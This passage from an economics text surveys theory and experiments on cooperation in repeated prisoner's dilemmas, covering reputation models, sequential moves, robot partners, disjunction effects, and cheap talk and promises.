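Cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is at least about 1 percent. In a game of only ten rounds, that chance would have to be at least about 9 percent.

A selfish partner can take advantage of this. If he defects while she cooperates, he gains 10 points but reveals that he is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect in every remaining round, which costs him 15 points a round compared with continued cooperation. He does better to imitate a tit-for-tat player until the end is near. Since both kinds of partner now cooperate, she can't learn from his cooperation which kind he is. She still thinks he is probably selfish, but she cooperates because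 even a selfish partner will cooperate for now.

This stops working when few rounds are left. With two rounds to go, a selfish partner defects in both, so a player will cooperate in the first only if she thinks the chance that her partner is playing tit-for-tat is at least 46 percent. Kreps and colleagues describe play near the end as very complex and do not work it out in full. They do prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. If the game is long enough, every equilibrium of the kind they consider, in which each player's later moves must also make sense, therefore includes a lot of cooperation. With a 5 percent doubt in the example, however, the proof rules out defection only before about the last 139 rounds, and only if the players do not settle on an equilibrium that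 is worse for both. Shorter games can therefore have less cooperative equilibria.

Cooperation until near the end remains rational even if she knows that he is selfish, as long as his selfishness is not common knowledge. If he is not sure that she knows, he imitates a tit-for-tat player in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she gains from the pretence too.

The result is much weaker in a second version of the model, where a player may be unsure whether her partner prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting her. Cooperation then requires both players to have this doubt, and even so, some equilibria have no long-run cooperation. A slight chance that the partner has this preference helps less than a slight chance that he will reciprocate whatever happens, because a partner who prefers mutual cooperation still cooperates only if he expects her to cooperate.

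### Tests with human and computer partners

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games*, tested both versions of the model. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the idea that players cooperate to build a reputation. Both experiments varied the chance that a participant's partner was a pre-programmed player. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) report in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that behaviour in both was consistent with the model.

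Andreoni and Miller had each participant make 200 choices under one of four conditions. In one, participants played 20 games of ten rounds with human partners. In two others, the games were the same, but the partner had a 50 percent or 0.1 percent chance of being a computer that played tit-for-tat. In the fourth, participants changed partners after every round. Participants cooperated most when the chance of a computer partner was 50 percent and least when they changed partners every round. By the end of the ten-round conditions, more than 60 percent of participants cooperated in the first round of a game, and fewer than 10 percent in the last.

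A 0.1 percent chance of being paired with a computer made no significant difference compared with having only human partners. This is consistent with the model if participants already thought that some people reciprocate or are generous. They would have been right, because some participants kept cooperating throughout the 200 single rounds, where they had no reputation to build. Andreoni and Miller conclude that the population includes a significant number of "altruistic types". In 1996, Russell Cooper and colleagues also compared single rounds with ten-round games. They too found signs of both altruism and reputation building, but neither explained all the results.

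The effect of experience is a further test of the model, since players who keep meeting defection near the end have reason to defect earlier. In a 1986 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, participants played 25 games of ten rounds. The average round in which they intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's games with human partners, by contrast, the first defection came later as the session went on. Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Players initially began defecting earlier, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the participants never defected first, even when this cost them a lot, so they were not selfish players imitating reciprocators.

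Other evidence suggests that players do not reason about reputation as the model requires. John Kagel and Peter McGee had teams of two play each other and studied the messages between teammates. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same. James Cox and colleagues ran an experiment in which one player moved before the other. Revealing the second player's past behaviour increased cooperation, even though it removed the doubt that reputation depends on.

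### Optimism near the end of the game

In the eight-round games of Aoyagi and colleagues, students who had seen seven rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation thought their partner would cooperate in the eighth with a probability of less than 60 percent. In the games of random length, students with the same history put it above 95 percent. The students clearly understood that a known ending makes cooperation less likely, even though their partners had shown no sign of defecting.

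They still underestimated how quickly cooperation would break down. Among pairs that had cooperated until then, their predictions of cooperation were nearly exact for the sixth round but 13 percentage points too high for the seventh. An error of this size can affect when a player starts to defect. Suppose a student is sure that her partner will cooperate in the sixth round. If she defects then, she earns 63 points and then 39 in the seventh, or 102 in total. If she waits until the seventh round to defect, she earns 51 in the sixth, then 63 if her partner is still cooperating and 39 if he is not. Both players defect in the eighth round in either case. She expects to earn more by waiting if she thinks he is more likely than not to cooperate in the seventh. If she overestimates that chance by 13 percentage points, she will wait even when the true chance is 38 percent.

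The best reply to how students played was to cooperate conditionally for five rounds and defect from the sixth. The most common strategy was to defect from the seventh round, and the next most common was to defect only in the eighth. For about 80 percent of students, the best reply to their own beliefs was more cooperative than the best reply to actual play. During the session, students learned to expect earlier defection and defected earlier themselves, but each small overestimate of how long others would cooperate delayed the next shift towards earlier defection.

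The students' optimism helped cooperation, as doubt does in the reputation model, but it was a more specific belief. They expected their partner to defect eventually, only a little later than he did.

### Expecting defection or intending to defect

Pessimists may defect because they expect their partner to defect, but deciding to defect may also lead people to expect the same of others. In both main experiments here, students stated their expectations after choosing what to do. They could have reported a low opinion of their partner to justify a choice they had made for other reasons, or used their own choice to guess what their partner would do.

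Psychologists call the tendency to think that others behave as we do the false consensus effect. Aoyagi and colleagues found signs of it when they compared how many students followed a strategy with how many others those students expected to follow it. These are their estimates for some of the common strategies, in percent:

| Length of game | Strategy | Students who followed it | Share of others they expected to follow it |
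|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | Tit-for-tat | 36 | 25 |
| **Random** | Grim trigger | 18 | 80 |
| **Random** | Always cooperate | 11 | 80 |
| **Random** | Always defect | 9 | 100 |
| **Eight rounds** | Grim trigger, but defect from round 7 | 30 | 43 |
| **Eight rounds** | Grim trigger, but defect in round 8 | 22 | 50 |
| **Eight rounds** | Tit-for-tat | 9 | 53 |
| **Eight rounds** | Always defect | 12 | 7 |

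The pessimism of the students who always defected in the games of random length is hard to explain by experience alone. A partner's first move cannot depend on what a student is about to do, and more than 80 percent of first moves in the later games were cooperative. Unless these students were in unusually uncooperative sessions, they had seen plenty of cooperation and still predicted defection. Their decision to defect may therefore have caused some of their pessimism. The same could be true of the low predictions for the eighth round, since many of the students who made them had just decided to defect.

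The always-defectors in the eight-round games went against this pattern, since they expected hardly anyone else to behave as they did. If people generally invented pessimistic beliefs to excuse defection, these students should have done so too. Those who played tit-for-tat in the games of random length also underestimated how many others would play it. Projection therefore occurs but does not account for all stated beliefs.

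Single-round experiments leave the same ambiguity. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent as the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) increased. Participants' predictions closely followed this rise, even though each person played only once and had no experience to go on. They may have worked out how others would respond to the payoffs, or imagined that others would respond as they did. In public-goods games, people who expect higher contributions also contribute more, but Alexander Smith has argued that treating this link as purely causal overstates the effect of beliefs.

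Asking players about their expectations could also change how they play, by making them think harder about the partner. Rachel Croson found in 2000 that asking reduced cooperation in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In their games of random length, Aoyagi and colleagues found that first-round cooperation was 11 points higher after the questions began. But cooperation was already rising with experience, and after they adjusted for that, the difference fell to about 2 points and was no longer significant. In the eight-round games, the difference was never more than about 1 point, and cooperation was similar to that in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and no questions. An effect of a few points could have gone undetected, but not one large enough to produce the gap between optimists and pessimists.

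Changes over time give better evidence that beliefs influence choices. Gill and Rosokha's experiment compared students who had made the same opening move in the first game and had similar experiences afterward. Those who were more optimistic in the first game were more likely to open with cooperation in later ones. If beliefs had only reflected the first choice, they would not have helped predict later choices. A lasting trait could still have affected both beliefs and later choices, such as a cooperative disposition that the first choice didn't fully reveal. There is stronger evidence that chance encounters influenced choices, because students could not choose their partners. Those whose last partner had opened with cooperation were 8 percentage points more likely to do so themselves.

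Andreoni and Miller's conditions come closest to a direct test, because the experimenters set the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer. Participants with a 50 percent chance cooperated more than those with a 0.1 percent chance, and their own intentions cannot have caused that difference in the odds. But the 50 percent group also played against the computer in about half their games, so they had experience of a partner that always returned cooperation. Some of their extra cooperation may have come from that experience rather than from what they expected beforehand.

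## Experiments that remove doubt about the partner

Andreoni and Miller told participants the odds of meeting a tit-for-tat computer, but those with a 50 percent chance still had to guess which kind of partner they had in each game. Experimenters can remove more of the doubt by letting a player see her partner's move before she chooses, or by telling her which strategy he follows. If doubt causes defection, she should cooperate more, but only in games where she would want to cooperate with a partner she was sure of.

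### Seeing the partner's move first

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first in every round and the other sees that move before replying. In the running example (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12) with δ = 1/2, a second mover who cooperates only after cooperation never gets the sucker's payoff of 12, because she answers defection with defection and earns 25. She still faces the temptation to defect when the first mover cooperates. If he will keep cooperating as long as she does, she can earn 80 points by cooperating throughout, or 75 by exploiting him once and facing defection afterwards. She should therefore return his cooperation, as she should whenever δ is above the critical level of 0.4.

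The first mover, by contrast, can lose by cooperating but can't exploit a conditional cooperator, because she would answer his defection in the same round. If he knows that she cares only about points, he can work out that she will return his cooperation. He then chooses between 80 points and the 50 from mutual defection. So although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under exactly the same condition as before, neither player needs any particular confidence to cooperate once that condition holds.

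In practice the first mover doesn't know what the second mover cares about. Suppose he thinks she will return cooperation with probability p and will otherwise always defect. By cooperating he gains 30 points if she returns it and loses 13 if she does not, so cooperating is worthwhile on average only if p exceeds 13/43, or about 0.30. When both move at once, the threshold belief p* is 0.72. The threshold is much lower for a first mover because defecting against a conditional cooperator earns him 50 points rather than 75. Moving in turn therefore gives him a better reason to expect cooperation and removes his temptation to exploit it.

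Ghidoni and Suetens tested the effect with 540 participants in Valencia, using all six games from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. Each participant played 50 repeated games with the same payoffs and δ. A third of the participants moved simultaneously, and the rest drew the role of first or second mover before each repeated game. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of each of the last 20 games, from the *Online Appendix to "The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games"*. The last column counts only second movers whose partner had just cooperated.

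| R | δ | p* when moves are simultaneous | Simultaneous | Sequential, both roles | First movers | Second movers after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.16 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.27 | 79 | 84 | 89 | 89 |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 51 | 92 | 95 | 93 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 16 | 54 | 62 | 73 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 25 | 65 | 70 | 83 |
| 32 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 44 |

Moving in turn increased cooperation by 38 to 41 percentage points in the games with thresholds of 0.38, 0.72 and 0.81. It made no significant difference in the two games with lower thresholds, where most people already cooperated, or in the game where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The increases reached this size only after participants had gained experience. In the running example at δ = 1/2, the gain over all 50 games was only 15 points and was not significant.

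Some of the increase may be due to the first mover no longer being tempted to defect, rather than to reduced doubt. Second movers provide cleaner evidence because they gain as much from exploiting a cooperator as players in the simultaneous game do. In the running example at δ = 1/2, 73 percent of second movers cooperated after seeing their partner cooperate, while only 16 percent of players cooperated when they had to guess their partner's move. This comparison is still imperfect, because a second mover may feel obliged to repay a partner who took a risk for her.

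First movers remained more cautious than their expected earnings justified. In that game, 73 percent of second movers returned cooperation. If they kept doing so and the others always defected, a first mover could expect about 68 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting, yet 38 percent of first movers defected. Ghidoni and Suetens found that first movers cooperated more as the expected gain from cooperating grew, but that cooperation did not jump at the point where it began to earn more than defection. They suggest that many people dislike ending up with less than their partner, which would make them demand better odds before cooperating.

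### When a selfish partner would not return cooperation

The last row of the table is harder to explain if players are selfish. With R = 32 and δ = 1/2, a second mover earns 64 points by continuing to cooperate and 75 by exploiting her partner, so she has no selfish reason to return his cooperation. Even so, 44 percent returned cooperation. Most of this cooperation came from a small number of people. Of the 54 participants who ever saw a first mover cooperate, 18 cooperated in return more than half the time.

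These 18 people also played as first movers, and 14 of them then cooperated less often than would have maximised their earnings, given how others in their group responded, compared with 19 of the other 36. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but we would expect this pattern if people who like mutual cooperation and fear exploitation cooperate when they can see that it is safe and hold back when they have to go first.

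Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, turned this idea into a model. Only the player herself knows how much she values mutual cooperation, but everyone knows how these values vary in the population. Suppose a player values each round of mutual cooperation at 42 points instead of 32. With a partner who is sure to cooperate conditionally, she gets the equivalent of 84 points from cooperating and 75 from defecting, so she cooperates. In a simultaneous game, she would lose 13 points by cooperating if her partner turned out to be a defector, so she needs to believe that at least 59 percent of people cooperate.

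In the model's equilibrium, players cooperate if their taste for cooperation is above a cutoff. The share of players above the cutoff is also the chance of meeting a cooperator. Dal Bó and Fréchette's calculation takes this probability, p, as given, but here it depends on how many people find the risk of cooperating acceptable. People with a moderate taste for cooperation defect because too few others cooperate, and their defection makes cooperation riskier for everyone else, so doubt is partly self-fulfilling.

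Moving in turn weakens this process. A second mover who has seen her partner cooperate runs no risk, so even a fairly weak preference for cooperation may be enough for her to cooperate too. First movers can expect this, so more of them are willing to cooperate. The model predicts that second movers who have seen cooperation will cooperate most, followed by first movers and then by players in the simultaneous game.

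Kartal and Müller's experiment at the University of Vienna, which used the same game with R = 32 and δ = 1/2, supported this order. In the first rounds of all repeated games, 17 percent of players cooperated when moves were simultaneous. In the sequential version, 31 percent of first movers cooperated. Among second movers, 62 percent cooperated after the first mover cooperated and 3 percent after the first mover defected. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of first rounds with sequential moves and in 4 percent with simultaneous ones. The gain is therefore 14 points if first movers are compared with players in the simultaneous game, and 15 points if mutual cooperation is compared, although Ghidoni and Suetens describe it as about 20.

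Moving in turn clearly increased cooperation in Vienna but hardly did in Valencia, although the game was the same. The difference in how many second movers returned cooperation could explain this. For cooperating to be worthwhile, a selfish first mover in this game needs a probability of at least 13/27, or 0.48, that the second mover will return it. At the Vienna rate of 62 percent, he could expect about 54 points from cooperating, compared with 50 from defecting. At the Valencia rate of 44 percent, he could expect only 49 from cooperating. In Kartal and Müller's model, a population with a stronger taste for cooperation cooperates more at the same payoffs. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, participants in Vienna kept the same role throughout.

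### Playing a robot that never forgives

Seeing the partner's move before replying protects only the second mover. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed doubt about the whole strategy by replacing the partner with a computer that played grim trigger. Participants read a description of the strategy and had to pass a quiz on it. Before each decision, the screen showed what the computer would choose in that round. Participants therefore had no reason to fear exploitation as long as they had not defected, and they presumably did not care about the computer's earnings.

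The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, which makes the critical δ exactly 0.5. To maximise expected earnings, a participant should cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round if it is below. Each person played 24 repeated games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. The first two samples were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, who took part over Zoom, and 149 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 101 Irvine students later played longer games in the laboratory. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the first round.

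| δ | Students on Zoom | Online workers | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| 0.4 | over half | over half | nearly half |
| 0.67 | | | 70 |
| 0.7 | 76 | 74 | |
| 0.85 | | | 78 |

Duffy and colleagues had no comparison group with human partners, but they used Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey to predict how people would have played one another. At δ = 0.7, they predicted 56 percent cooperation among beginners and 63 percent after 25 repeated games. The students on Zoom cooperated 76 percent of the time against the robot. By this rough comparison, first-round defection was between a third and a half lower without doubt about the partner. The real effect of removing doubt may be larger, because people playing a robot also lose one motive to cooperate, the wish to help their partner.

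At δ = 0.1, where defection earns more, the difference is reversed. Only 10 percent of the students cooperated with the robot, compared with a predicted 16 percent for experienced players with human partners. Certainty made these students respond more to the value of cooperation, rather than simply cooperate more often.

Almost a quarter of the students defected in the first round at δ = 0.7, although they knew that the robot would cooperate. Doubt about the partner cannot explain this. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain it either, because even at δ = 0.67 defection would be the better choice only for an implausibly risk-averse participant. Only 2 of the 100 students on Zoom, 1 of the 149 online workers and 3 of the 101 students in the laboratory made the best choice in every round.

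Many participants cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end. About three quarters of the students in the laboratory did this at least once. The chance of another round never changes, so waiting to defect is always a mistake. At δ = 0.85, breaking off cooperation gains 45 points at once and loses an expected 255 later. Participants did this more often as they gained experience, so it was not just a beginner's mistake. If the partner had been human, an observer might have mistaken such a defection for a sudden loss of trust.

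More than half of each sample also cooperated at least once after defecting earlier in the same game. Against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, this loses 15 points and gains nothing. With a human partner, it would look like an attempt to restore cooperation. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been checking whether the computer did what the screen said, or may have pressed the wrong button, but a quarter to a third of each sample made this mistake in at least three games.

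Their own explanation is that people only partly work out what cooperation is worth, and fall back on habits from outside the laboratory when they are unsure. Those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, earned more and responded more strongly to δ. Among those with lower scores, people who described themselves as patient tended to cooperate more, although patience has no bearing on a game that is over within minutes. These people were uncertain about the game rather than the partner, so reassurance about the partner would not remove their uncertainty. Researchers who infer players' beliefs from their moves may therefore mistake confusion about the game for pessimism about the partner.

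A computerised partner leaves plenty of doubt if people don't know how it plays. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play with learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit. But as Duffy and colleagues point out, participants did not know the algorithms' exact strategies, so the experiment did not remove doubt about the partner's next move.

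### When knowing the partner's move reduces cooperation

In a single round, doubt can have the opposite effect. In *Thinking through Uncertainty*, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) had 80 Princeton students play single-round games for money, supposedly against a different person each time. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, T was 85, R was 75, P was 30 and S was 25. The students played each dilemma three times, scattered among other games: once without knowing the other player's choice, once after learning that he had cooperated, and once after learning that he had defected.

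People cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew their partner had defected, 16 percent when they knew the partner had cooperated, and 37 percent when they did not know the partner's move. If people who did not know the move behaved like a mixture of the two known cases, the last figure would lie between 3 and 16 percent. At least 18 percent of choices (37 minus 16 minus 3) must have come from people who cooperated without knowing the move but would have defected if they had known it, whichever it was. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that someone who would make the same choice whatever she learned should make it without learning anything. Shafir and Tversky called such reversals disjunction effects.

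Shu Li and John Taplin repeated the comparison in *Examining Whether There Is a Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2002), as did Jerome Busemeyer, Mervin Matthew and Zheng Wang in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (2006). These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | Partner known to have defected | Partner known to have cooperated | Partner's move unknown |
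|---|---|---|---|
| **Shafir and Tversky** | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| **Li and Taplin** | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| **Busemeyer and colleagues** | 9 | 16 | 34 |

The effect was almost as large in the 2006 experiment as in the original, but much smaller in Li and Taplin's. Doubt alone therefore does not always produce a large effect.

Shafir and Tversky thought that people who are unsure of a partner's move fail to think through each possibility separately. While both moves are open, a player may see the game from the pair's point of view, and 75 points each is better than 30 each. Once she knows her partner's move, she chooses only between 85 and 75 points for herself, or between 30 and 25. Rachel Croson found that people cooperate less in single rounds if asked to predict the partner's move. This fits Shafir and Tversky's explanation, because predicting focuses attention on one possibility without providing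 any information.

They also suggested that people act as if their own cooperation could bring about their partner's, even if they would deny believing this. Alternatively, a player may treat her own choice as evidence of what people like her do. If she thinks her partner is 60 percent likely to cooperate when she cooperates and 40 percent likely when she defects, then with the payoffs above she expects 55 points from cooperating and 52 from defecting. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since her choice cannot affect his. Either way, this reason to cooperate disappears once she learns what he has done.

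Busemeyer and colleagues used the mathematics of quantum theory, in which two unresolved possibilities can interfere with each other instead of averaging out. Such a model can reproduce the percentages, but a good fit does not show what people were thinking. The simpler explanations at least suggest further tests, such as checking whether the effect grows when people believe their partner is similar to them.

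### Whether cooperation is the best reply

The best reply to a partner differs between these games, which can explain why certainty seems to increase cooperation in some experiments and not in others. Above the critical δ, a selfish player who learns that her partner is a conditional cooperator no longer has a reason to defect. In a single round, a selfish player who learns her partner's move has nothing to fear and clearly gains by defecting. The robot experiment shows both effects in the same people. When δ was 0.7, they apparently cooperated more with robots than they would have with human partners, and when δ was 0.1, they apparently cooperated less.

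However, the best reply in points does not fully explain how second movers choose. In the game with R = 32 and δ = 1/2, defecting on a first mover who has cooperated earns more points than cooperating, yet 44 percent of second movers in Valencia and 62 percent in Vienna returned cooperation. Only 16 percent of Shafir and Tversky's students did so, although they had much less to gain by defecting. The temptation g, which is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation, was about 0.2 in their game and 2.6 in the other.

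How a player learns of her partner's move may affect her response. A first mover who cooperates knowingly risks being exploited by the second mover, and with δ = 1/2 she has an even chance of playing another round with him. Shafir and Tversky's students learned of the other player's choice through a random bonus, so the other player had not taken a risk in the hope that they would cooperate in return. Gratitude or a sense of obligation could make cooperation the best reply for many people in the sequential game but not in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Even in single-round sequential games, however, the results vary with the payoffs and the participants, as Ghidoni and Suetens note in their review of earlier experiments.

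## Why talk without commitment might change behaviour

An experimenter can show a player her partner's move or replace him with a robot whose strategy she knows. Outside the laboratory, she often has only his word for what he will do. Economists call his message cheap talk if it binds nobody and leaves the payoffs unchanged. In a prisoner's dilemma, she seems to learn nothing from such a message, because a partner who plans to defect would also say that he will cooperate.

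In a model where "bad" players always choose conflict and normal players may cooperate, *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that the listener's equilibrium behaviour does not depend on what the speaker says, because both kinds of player want the listener to cooperate.

### Farrell's case and Aumann's objection

Talk can carry information when speaker and listener want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant who would enjoy a demanding job only if she has high ability, and an employer who wants to give her that job only if she does. She gains nothing by lying about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If the job paid so well that she wanted it in any case, her word would be worthless. (There is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything, but Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when two people share a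 language and the speaker has no reason to lie.)

Two tests have been proposed for a statement about what the speaker plans to do. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed her. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player's "I will cooperate" fails both tests. She would defect even if her partner believed her, and she wants him to cooperate whatever she plans to do.

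In a stag hunt, a statement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. One of them announces that she will hunt stag. If the other believes her, he will hunt stag too, and she will keep her word because 9 is better than 8. Joseph Farrell therefore thought that the other hunter should believe her. Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that she would make the same announcement if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would get 8 instead of 7 if he believed her. Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games* that Farrell only requires a statement to be self-committing, while Aumann requires it to be self-signalling as well.

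Farrell conceded that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses her move first and her message afterwards. It is less clear that the criticism holds if she speaks first, because a hunter who says she will hunt stag, and expects the other hunter to believe her, has no reason to plan to hunt rabbits.

### The same dispute in a repeated dilemma

The repeated game has the same structure if players choose only between grim trigger and always defect. These are the rescaled payoffs:

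| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −l |
| **Always defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Suppose a player announces that she will play grim trigger, and her partner will do the same if he believes her. The announcement is self-committing if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g, which is the condition for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. It is self-signalling only if a player who plans to always defect would not want her partner to believe it. But such a player gets 1 + g if he believes her and 0 if he does not, so she gains from deceiving him at any δ, and Aumann's objection holds.

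In the running example (T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12) at δ = 3/4, a defector earns 125 points if her partner believes her message and 100 if he does not. A sincere player gains more from being believed, earning 160 points instead of 87. But sending the message does not reduce a player's payoff, so the 25-point gain is reason enough for a defector to send it.

Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to two firms that talk about restricting output, but note that the invitation would be self-signalling if a firm that cheated ended up worse off than if the two had never tried to collude. Firms might punish a cheater this harshly by flooding the market. No punishment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is harsh enough, because a player who always defects gets at least P in every round, whatever her partner does.

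Farrell's argument still partly applies here. At δ = 3/4, a speaker whose partner believes her earns 35 points more by keeping her word than by breaking it. She should keep it if she thinks the chance that he believes her and plays grim trigger is above the threshold belief p*, which is 0.27. At δ = 1/2, that chance would have to be above 0.72. If Farrell is right, announcements should be more credible where cooperation requires little confidence in the partner.

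### Charness's test

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection with 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them students. In the main game, two players earned 90 pesetas each if both chose B and 70 each if both chose A. If they chose differently, the one who chose A earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. A player could expect to earn more from B only if she thought the chance of her partner choosing B was above 0.67, 0.86 or 0.88 respectively. A player who planned to choose A earned 10 pesetas more if she persuaded her partner to choose B.

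In each pair, one player marked on a form which move she intended to make, and the other read it before choosing. Some participants had to choose their move before filling in the form, some sent no messages, and 18 played a prisoner's dilemma in which B was the cooperative move. Everyone played ten times with changing partners. The figures are percentages:

| | Senders who announced B | Senders who chose B after announcing it | Receivers who chose B after that message | Pairs in which both chose B |
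|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Message, then move** | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 |
| **Move, then message** | 82 | 57 | 56 | 38 |
| **No message** | | | | 16 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message then move** | 79 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

When the message came first, it was highly informative, even though a sender who planned to choose A would have gained by announcing B. The results were almost the same in riskier versions of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders announced cooperation and then defected, and few receivers believed them. People were evidently willing to lie on paper, so feeling bound by what they had written cannot alone explain why messages worked in the main game.

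The order of message and move mattered, as Farrell had suggested, although the receiver could not see the sender's move in either case. Charness thinks choosing a move before sending the message may draw attention to the sender's reason to mislead. But only six groups played the version in which the sender chose first. Two settled almost entirely on B and two almost entirely on A, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages under the strictest statistical test.

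An experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness describes, also supports Aumann. When both players sent a message, they chose B 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Even when both had announced B, they chose it only half the time. They did so 96 percent of the time in a similar game where a player who planned to choose A had nothing to gain from deceiving her partner. When Charness used the first game's payoffs with only one sender, both players chose B in 84 percent of pairs. The second message may therefore have made players less likely to choose B. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* predicts a similar effect. In its model, players think only a few steps ahead, and letting both talk improves payoffs in some games and lowers them in others.

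How far these results carry over to repeated dilemmas probably depends on how much a liar stands to gain. In Charness's main game, a player gained half as much from deceiving a partner as from mutual coordination on B (10 pesetas compared with 20). In the running example, the corresponding ratio is 0.42 at δ = 3/4 (25 points compared with 60) and 0.83 at δ = 1/2 (25 compared with 30).

### What a message could change

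The most direct possibility is that a player believes what her partner says and puts a higher probability p on his being a conditional cooperator. Andres models this route, and it is what people usually mean when they say that talk reduces uncertainty. Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024) found in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* that talk made people in a prisoner's dilemma experiment more optimistic about their partners and also made their beliefs more precise. The added precision should matter mainly to players who are averse to ambiguity.

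Players can also use talk to agree on a strategy, including how to respond if one of them cheats. Cooper and Kühn, in *Communication and Cooperation*, study a two-period game between two firms. In the first period, each firm earns 60 if both set a high price, but a firm that undercuts the other earns 114. In the second, they can settle on a high, medium or low price, which earns each firm 120, 90 or 30. Firms that cooperate throughout earn 180 each. A firm that undercuts earns a total of 234 if they then settle on the high price, 204 if they settle on the medium price, and 144 if they settle on the low one. Cooperating is therefore more profitable than undercutting only if both firms expect undercutting to be punished with the low price.

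In Cooper and Kühn's earlier experiment with this game, threats to punish cheating increased cooperation more than any other message. In a later one, players chose from a fixed list of messages. When they took turns sending them, they reached more agreements but did not cooperate more, because they did not specify punishments any more often. A threat tells a player how her partner will respond if she defects, so it reduces her temptation to defect rather than her fear about his next move.

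A promise may also change what a player wants to do without changing what she expects her partner to do. Suppose both players have promised to cooperate for as long as the other does, and breaking the promise feels as bad as losing 5 points. Always defecting is then worth 5 points less, so in the running example the threshold falls from 0.27 to 0.17 at δ = 3/4 and from 0.72 to 0.44 at δ = 1/2. A player could therefore start to cooperate without becoming more confident in her partner. If breaking her word felt worse than losing 13 points, she would cooperate even in a single round with someone she was sure would defect.

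Finally, talk could reveal what kind of person the partner is. If some selfish people are reluctant to make promises they intend to break, a promise is evidence of goodwill. In Kydd's model, a trustworthy player who heard a promise would raise t, her estimate of the probability that her partner is trustworthy too. This would reduce her uncertainty about his motives, and therefore about his next move.

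### Promises and guilt

These possibilities are easier to separate in a trust game. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used one with an investor and an agent. If the investor stayed out, each got $5. If she went in, the agent could take $14 and leave her with nothing, or he could roll a die. Rolling gave him $10 whatever the result, and gave her $12 unless the die showed a one, which left her with nothing. An investor who got nothing therefore never learned whether the agent had taken the $14 or rolled a one. Each pair played once, at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

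In some sessions the agent could first write the investor a message in his own words, and in others the investor could write to the agent. The experimenters also tried a version in which staying out paid $7 each. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | Investor went in | Agent rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5 for staying out, no messages** | 56 | 44 | 20 |
| **$5, agent writes** | 74 | 67 | 50 |
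| **$5, investor writes** | 67 | 39 | 26 |
| **$7, no messages** | 23 | 25 | 8 |
| **$7, agent writes** | 47 | 49 | 31 |

Reduced doubt explains the investors' behaviour well. When agents could write, investors' average estimate of the share of agents who would roll rose from 41 to 59 percent in the $5 version and from 33 to 57 percent in the $7 version. But reduced doubt cannot explain why more agents rolled. An agent's choice counted only if the investor had already gone in, so the agent had no reason to fear what the investor might do.

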